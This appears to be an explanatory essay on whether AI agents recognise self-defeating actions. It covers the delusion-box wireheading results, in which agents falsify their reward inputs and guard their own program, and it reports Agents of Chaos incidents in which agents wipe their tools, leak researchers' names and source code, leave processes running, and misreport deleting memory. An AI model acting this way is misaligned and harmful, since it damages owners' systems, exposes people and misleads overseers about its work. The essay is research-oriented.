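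Müller and Cannon start from the way people move between narrower and wider views of a task. An adult playing chess with a young child might decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A machine that realises it needs electricity to keep playing has also taken a wider view. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of this would stop before considering whether winning was worthwhile. They think warnings about superintelligent AI assume an arbitrary limit, because these warnings describe a machine that is clever enough to take over the world but unable to question its goal.

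In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that a machine could reflect on its goal but would rarely have a reason to change it. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could judge another goal, such as protecting ecosystems, only by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and it will usually make more if it keeps its own goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. The machine would change its goal if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it for refusing and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed, because changing would then lead to more paperclips.

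Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", a Go program can consider whether keeping promises is better, all else being equal, and correctly conclude that it isn't. Someone who thinks some goals are objectively better will not accept that definition, and Häggström leaves open whether they are right. Even if such moral facts exist, an agent might discover them without being moved to act on them.

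Häggström's reply is weaker on the case of a machine that recognises a worthier goal and switches to it. He says this would show that its goal had never simply been to make paperclips. But then no change of goal could count against his view, because it would always reveal a different original goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently in theory from stronger claims that people draw from it. Müller and Cannon observe that humans revise their goals, but this doesn't refute the theoretical claim, since an intelligent agent that never revised its goals would still be possible.

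This dispute does not settle whether an agent can see that it is harming its own goal. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that could supposedly have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not thoughts such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". The program needs only the first thought to recognise a self-destructive action. Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as a capacity for instrumental reasoning, which includes working out what would harm one's goal. On his view, the robot that earns a point for each puddle it mops could be brilliant at foreseeing what would lower its score without ever questioning whether its goal is worthwhile.

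Neither side explains how the program comes to think "I". Müller and Cannon call the idea of a self especially problematic for AI and set it aside. Häggström's argument requires an even richer self-model. To compare keeping its goal with changing it, a machine must represent the goal and predict what it would do with a different one. The "ignorant" agent in formal studies of self-modification would give both options the same value. Häggström's argument therefore assumes a reflective self-model and doesn't show that intelligence would produce one.

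### An agent that falsifies its own observations

The *delusion box* is a test of what an intelligent agent would knowingly do to itself. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device through which all of an agent's observations pass. The agent can program the device to change them in any way it likes. Ring and Orseau compared four agents based on AIXI:

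| What the agent tries to maximise | Does it keep using the box? | What the box can give it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it observes | Yes | The highest reward at every step |
| Its chance of observing its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes | The observations that count as success |
| Its correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | Observations that are easy to predict |
| What it learns about its environment | No | Little beyond what it programmed itself |

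The agents don't start out knowing that there is a box. Let p be the reward-seeking agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects per step without using the box. The highest possible reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. A robot that can earn 0.25 per step without the box will use it by the time it is 57% sure that the box exists, while one that can earn 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

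The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If cleaning the floor takes ten steps and the box can display a clean floor in three, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 (2⁷) chance that the box exists.

The reward-seeking agent hasn't overlooked anything. It can program the box to change only the reward, so it may still see that the floor is wet. It keeps its utility function and falsifies the input, whereas the hedonistic agent replaced its utility function with one that was easier to satisfy. Ring and Orseau say that from the agent's perspective, "it is just doing its job". Using the box isn't self-defeating, because the agent loses nothing by its own measure, although its designer would be disappointed.

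In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes giving agents goals about the world as their models represent it, rather than about their observations. He cares about his dogs even when he can't see or hear them, he explains, and would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were. A robot with this kind of goal would predict that the box would make the floor look dry while leaving it wet, so the robot would have no reason to use the box. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. The proposal also requires designers to describe the floor well enough for the robot to find it in a world model that the robot hasn't learned yet.

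Such a robot can only recognise that the box would harm its goal if its world model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He has general intelligence and a reflective self-model, but he is wrong about the object in his hand.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose program the environment can read and rewrite. With a delusion box, the reward-seeking agent then behaves, in a simplified case, exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own program. It can get the highest reward as long as it remains the same agent, so it has a strong reason to keep watching for threats. But its concern for its program didn't arise from intelligence alone, because Ring and Orseau made the program part of what the agent observes and made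 its calculation of value depend on which program would choose its later actions.

### Avoiding blunders without general intelligence

A chess program can recognise and avoid some self-defeating actions, such as moves that would ruin its position, without any of the breadth that Müller and Cannon associate with general intelligence. They point out that it has no information about the rest of the world, its own workings or even what the pieces look like.

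A simple chess program searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own next moves, up to some limit. It scores the resulting positions, then works backwards, assuming that each player will make the best choice. Suppose it can win a pawn, worth 1 point, but the opponent would then take its queen, worth 9. It scores the capture at 1 − 9 = −8 and a quiet move at 0, so it doesn't take the pawn. It has compared two actions and predicted that one would harm its goal. It can also calculate what would change if the queen stood on another square, so within chess it meets the "what if things had been different" standard of understanding.

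Programmers can give the chess program an accurate world model because, as Hibbard notes, the designer knows the environment completely in advance. The program can therefore foresee a checkmate without having experienced one. The world-model theorem doesn't apply to the program, because it has only one goal and because a player can't get from every position to every other, since pawns never move backwards. The program shows that an agent can have an excellent world model without being general.

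The program does need to represent which side it is playing, and it assumes that it will play well later. That assumption could cause a self-defeating action that its search can't detect. It might spend so long on early moves that it has to rush later ones. If its model contains only the board, it will keep predicting careful play while its clock runs down. A programmer could prevent this with a fixed time limit for each move, and the program still wouldn't represent anything about its own thinking. But if it had to set its own limit on an unfamiliar computer, it would need to measure how fast it was searching, which would give it a small model of its own performance.

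## What language-model agents know about their own actions

The chess program has an accurate world model because a programmer gave it the rules, but a *language model* has to build its own from text. Developers train it to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of documents. They can then turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools, so that it can send an email or delete a file by writing text.

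Most of the text a language model learns from describes what other people did and what came of it. Someone who writes about repairing a pump may have noticed things she doesn't mention, and may be better or worse at repairs than the model is. A model that learns from her account could therefore mispredict what will happen if it tries the same repair, or what it will do at the next step. But it could also fail because it has learned too little about pumps. To separate these explanations, researchers have to keep the facts about the world the same and vary only who takes the action.

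### Mistaking one's own guess for an expert's

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, analysed agents that take whatever action a model predicts a capable agent would take. Such an agent can suffer from an *auto-suggestive delusion*, a problem that Ortega and colleagues had described in 2021. The simplest example is a stock trader:

1. An expert knows from a private source whether a share is about to rise or fall, which are equally likely. She buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit.
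2. A model learns from records of her trades and profits that leave out her private source. In these records, a profit follows every purchase and every sale.
3. The model starts trading in her place. Without the source, it buys half the time and sells half the time, at random.
4. After buying, it predicts a profit with certainty, because the expert would have bought only if the price was about to rise. It actually makes a profit half the time.

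Suppose each trade gains or loses 10 dollars, minus a 1 dollar fee. The model expects to earn 9 dollars per trade, as the expert did, but it loses 1 dollar on average. If it could stay out of the market, every trade would be self-defeating. It correctly predicts the results of the expert's trades, but it treats its own random purchase as evidence of something only the expert could see. Joint AIXI could make a similar mistake, because it treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

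Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in conversation. Suppose a user asks a model about a research paper, and the model guesses that Maxwell wrote it. That claim is now part of the text the model has to continue. People who write such a sentence usually know who the author is, so the model may go on as if the guess were established. A coding agent that writes that its tests have passed, without having run any, could mislead itself in the same way. A larger model trained on more records of the same kind would still have this problem, since the trader already predicted the expert perfectly.

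### Expecting one's later choices to be worse than they are

An agent can also be wrong about its own next steps. Douglas and colleagues call one form of this mistake *predictor-policy incoherence* and illustrate it with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds earn 1 point. Any sequence that starts with a heart earns 1 point with probability one half, and all other sequences earn nothing. The best strategy is therefore to choose three diamonds.

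Suppose a model has learned from players who chose at random. Half of them started with a heart, and half of those won (a quarter of all players). The other half started with a diamond, and only a quarter of those won, by choosing two more diamonds (an eighth of all players). Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. If somebody asks the model to play as a winner would, it starts with a heart two thirds of the time.

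The model would have won every game it started with a diamond, because all the winners who started that way went on to choose two more diamonds and it would have done the same. But it chooses its opening as if a random player were going to finish the game, so it averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of a point when it could have scored 1. It acts as if its later choices will be worse than they are, so it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. The naive person who put off her report made the opposite mistake, expecting her later choices to be better than they were.

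### What training on its own actions changes

Both problems shrink when the model learns from records of its own actions. The trader would see that half of its purchases lose money. In the card game, the model could play many times and train on the games it won. Hearts win half the time and the model's diamonds always win, so each round of training doubles the odds that it will start with a diamond.

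| Who is playing | Chance of starting with a diamond | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model trained on their winning games | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of training on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the best possible policy in any game with finitely many situations, actions and steps, if the original players sometimes tried each action.

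They also tested it on small neural networks. In one game, the player had to set the 15 switches of a padlock to a secret code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The network first learned from experts who knew the whole code, so when it flipped one of the five varying switches, it tended to predict that the switch was now right. Training on its own games made it much better at recognising that the padlock was still locked, reducing the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18 on a scale where zero means no delusion. Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

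In noughts and crosses, two rounds of training on its own games raised a network's average score as first player against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83. Its measured incoherence fell after the first round but rose after the second. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees coherence only in the long run.

Douglas and colleagues did not test full-size language models. Developers train current assistants partly on their own outputs, for example by having people rate a model's answers and reinforcing the ones they prefer. This should reduce both problems, but the theory can't predict how much of either remains in a particular model.

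### Describing one's own habits

Models can learn some facts about themselves from training that never mentions those facts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that models trained on examples of a behaviour could afterwards describe it, although nobody had trained them to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that has this effect. They used *fine-tuning*, further training on a narrow set of examples, to give three open models new habits:

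- Gemma 2 9B learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards.
- Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B learned to write code with security flaws.
- Gemma 2 27B learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word.

The researchers then asked the models questions such as whether they preferred risk or safety. After ordinary fine-tuning, the answers matched the trained habit 100% of the time for gambling, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for two secret words. When the fine-tuning made only the simplest kind of change to a single layer of the network, the rates were 100%, 85%, 66% and 56%. Adding a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activity worked about as well.

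This self-knowledge was narrow. The steering vectors for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated, and applying one topic's vector to the other produced matching answers only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting a different "self-aware" persona for each topic instead of developing a single self-awareness.

A simpler explanation may be that the vector makes everything to do with risk more prominent, leading the model both to gamble and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. Asking the model how a stranger would choose could test this. If it described strangers as gamblers too, its answers about itself would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. Even a model that accurately describes its code as insecure might not use that knowledge to write better code.

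### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of that behaviour. In a typical question, a model read the start of a sentence and had to predict the second letter of its own continuation, without writing the continuation first. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number of examples of that behaviour. Both then had to predict the first model's behaviour on new kinds of task.

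| Model to predict | Correct predictions by the model itself | Correct predictions by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Since both models had similar evidence about the behaviour, the advantage suggests that each had some access to its own tendencies that the other lacked. But they needed training to use it. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

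The self-predictions also shifted when the model's behaviour changed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered other questions, but they didn't train it on any descriptions of the change. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a stored description of its former habits, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

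Binder and colleagues suspect that a model does this by *self-simulation*. If asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model might internally compute that it would write "Fuji" and then report "u". Its ordinary policy would then also serve as its self-model, as in one of the planning agents that had to escape a predator.

Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than simple guessing at predicting whether their review of a film would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long a response would be. A model can't compose a whole review internally before writing its first word. An agent on a long task depends on this kind of prediction, because a harmful step may come hundreds of tokens after the decision that led to it.

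The models also had no advantage in predicting their own responses to pressure. Llama predicted whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence its answer with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Guessing would have scored 50%. Evidently, a model can learn from examples that it gives in easily, but another model can learn this from them just as well.

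### The same mistake in two places

A model may be able to correct a mistake in a user's message yet leave the same mistake in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical mistakes either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer, which the model then continued. The mistakes ranged from slips on trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

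Tsui measured the difference as a *blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the mistake in its own answer ÷ success with the mistake in the user's message)

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer to the trivial questions 90.6% of the time when the user had made the mistake and 46.2% of the time when the mistake was in its own answer. Its blind spot, the relative drop between those two rates, was therefore 1 − 46.2/90.6, or 49%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. A model with a blind spot of 64.5% that corrected 80% of the user's mistakes would correct only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own answer.

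Ordinary ignorance can't explain the gap, because the models could correct the same mistakes when they came from the user. But this comparison doesn't show that the models lacked a belief about who had made the mistakes. Tsui wrote the mistakes into the models' answers, so the models hadn't made them. An answer is also a natural place to stop, whereas a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose text it is from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

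The blind spot probably comes from the models' training. Tsui examined collections of training examples, and in most of those meant for ordinary assistants, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". Two other collections came from *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering and often backtrack. The typical example contains 30 correction words in one of these collections and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of this kind of writing reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical mistakes, so the improvement probably came more from a habit of checking than from new facts.

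Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake was an even smaller intervention, and it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. With reasoning switched on, it reached the right answer in 89.4%. The word contains no information about the mistake or the model. It works like the simple monitors that interrupt an agent when progress stalls, except that the experimenter decided when to interrupt. Interrupting after every answer would remove the need to choose when, but it might also lead the model to abandon some correct answers.

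Tsui also looked at mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to correct at least that share. In the remaining cases, they may have lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. The 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in normal use.

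The blind spot was somewhat smaller in two closed-weight models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had little or none, and some did slightly better with mistakes in their own answers. The blind spot therefore seems to result mainly from how developers trained one type of model, rather than being inevitable in any agent without a richer self-model.

### Taking on tasks that one will fail

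An agent that knew its limits could avoid some mistakes by declining tasks beyond them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to solve programming problems. A model earned 1 dollar for solving a problem, lost 1 dollar for failing, and could decline at no cost. The researchers chose the problems so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success and could look back at the results of earlier contracts.

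If p is the chance of success, accepting a contract earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars. A model that estimates its chance at 70% expects to earn 40 cents. If its real chance is 40%, accepting is self-defeating because it loses 20 cents on average. A model would break even by accepting every contract or by declining every contract, and would earn an average of 50 cents per contract if it could perfectly predict its success.

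All the models overestimated their chances of success, and their average estimates stayed above 50% even after they had failed half the problems in their record. But their choices were approximately rational given those estimates. In this way they resemble the players who kept triggering pirate attacks until someone explained which planet was causing them.

Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 was given a similar record but hardly changed its estimates, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnet models.

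The models that improved became only slightly better at telling which problems they could solve. Their greater caution mattered more, because it let them act on differences they could already detect. Suppose a cautious model accepts a problem only if it estimates its chance of success at above 70%. It gives easy problems 90% and hard ones 75%, so it accepts them all. A few failures might lower those estimates to 85% and 65%. The model is still overconfident and ranks the problems as before, but it now declines the hard ones.

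In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using up to 70 tool calls for each. After each call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models were no better than the others at judging their chances, although reasoning had almost eliminated the blind spot in Tsui's test.

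These experiments can't fully separate a model's ignorance of itself from its ignorance of the task. A model might judge its own skill correctly but fail to notice what makes a problem hard. One could check by training a different model to predict the first one's successes, as Binder and colleagues did for other behaviour. They report that an earlier study tried this with models of about GPT-3's ability. Its results were mixed, but models generally had an advantage in predicting their own successes.

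Declining a task isn't proof of self-knowledge either. *From Imitation to Introspection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal definitions of ten abilities related to self-consciousness. One is *known unknowns*, which requires an agent facing something it doesn't know to choose a cautious response, worth more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. The contracts fit this definition because failing scored −1, declining 0 and succeeding 1. But a model that declined every contract would satisfy the definition on all the problems it couldn't solve, without knowing anything about itself. A good test therefore has to include tasks the model can do, as the contracts did.

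### Agents with real tools

Agents that run for days have more ways to harm themselves than models that answer one question at a time. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory files and access to a chat server. The agents could also run commands on their computers and edit their own operating instructions. Four of them, including Ash and Flux, ran on the language model Kimi K2.5, and the other two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses, so the study shows that certain failures can happen but not how common they are.

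Ash damaged its own tools while trying to protect a secret. A researcher who wasn't its owner had emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep it secret. When Ash revealed that it had a secret, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for other methods and suggested resetting the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this, and confirmed when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own computer and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash had lost access to its email, and its owner had to reinstall the software.

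If Ash's goal was to keep the password safe, the reset was self-defeating. It achieved nothing, and as Shapira and colleagues point out, Ash could have asked the researcher to change her password. They argue more generally that their agents lack the self-model they would need to recognise when a task is beyond them. This case doesn't establish that, though it may be true. Ash missed the crucial fact that the provider stored the message on its own server. A person with excellent self-knowledge might have made the same mistake if she believed that the only copy was on her computer. Ash had also called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, so it may have known that the reset would do harm.

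Other episodes in the same study involve mistakes about the agent itself:

| What the agent did | What it got wrong | What the missing fact was about |
|---|---|---|
| Ash wiped its email setup to destroy a message | The provider still had the message | The world |
| Flux answered its own messages | The other "Flux" was itself | Its identity |
| Ash announced that it would stop replying | It replied whenever someone new wrote to it | Its later behaviour |
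| Ash said that its record of a researcher was gone | The conversation it was still reading contained her or his name | Its memory |

Flux became confused after a researcher asked Ash to contact it and compare notes. The chat server marked Flux's messages with its user ID, and when Flux read them back, it thought they came from another copy of itself. It began publicly posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash, reading the same exchange, correctly observed that Flux was responding to its own messages. Flux realized this after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

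This is the closest any of these agents came to the messy shopper's situation, in which a person has the evidence but lacks the first-person belief. Ash and Flux ran on the same language model and could read the same messages, so a difference in general intelligence probably doesn't explain why only Ash recognised the problem at first. But their memories and earlier conversations differed, and the incident happened only once. Ash's observation didn't help Flux, because Ash did nothing about it. Tsui suggests that passing one agent's output to another could help with the self-correction blind spot, but the other agent also has to act on what it finds.

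Ash published a document naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained and demanded a series of remedies. Ash removed the names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server, but refused to delete its memory file entirely. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied when the next person addressed it. It had no way to mute the conversation, so it couldn't have kept its word even if it had predicted that it would reply. But it could have warned people that it would answer if they wrote to it. Its announcements may also have been more apologies than predictions, just as a person who says "I'll never speak of it again" may not be making a forecast.

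Ash also claimed to have deleted its record of the researcher who complained. It had removed the name from its files, but the name was still in the conversation it was processing. When another researcher pointed out the inconsistency, Ash correctly explained the difference between its files and its current conversation. So it had this information about its memory, or could work it out, but hadn't used it when it made the claim.

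The agents sometimes knew about a harm and still didn't prevent it. In another test, a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file that the monitoring would keep changing. Ash started two background programs with no instruction to stop and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later. But it left the existing programs running and offered to build a larger version. More information about itself would have added little, since it could already predict the problem.

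The longest loop was less clearly self-defeating. A researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which their owner had to pay for. But they were following their instructions, which had no stopping point. Whether the conversation harmed their goal depends on whether that goal was to follow the latest instruction or to serve their owner.

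### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 are the most recent models in these studies, apart from those that only graded answers. Barkan and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the self-prediction experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Developers have released more capable systems since then, and the older results show no clear trend. In Barkan and colleagues' test of single programming problems, stronger Claude models were less overconfident, but stronger GPT and Llama models were not. Reasoning helped models correct mistakes in their own answers but didn't help them predict whether they would finish a long task.

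A test of newer agents could combine Tsui's method with the kind of episode Shapira and colleagues observed. Researchers would give an agent a log in which some agent's actions keep making a task harder. They would label the log as the agent's own half the time and as a colleague's the other half, then ask what should happen next. An agent that missed the problem under both labels would probably be missing facts about the task. If it found the problem only when the log was labeled as a colleague's, missing facts couldn't fully explain the failure. Researchers would then have to let the agent continue the task to see whether it acted on its own advice.
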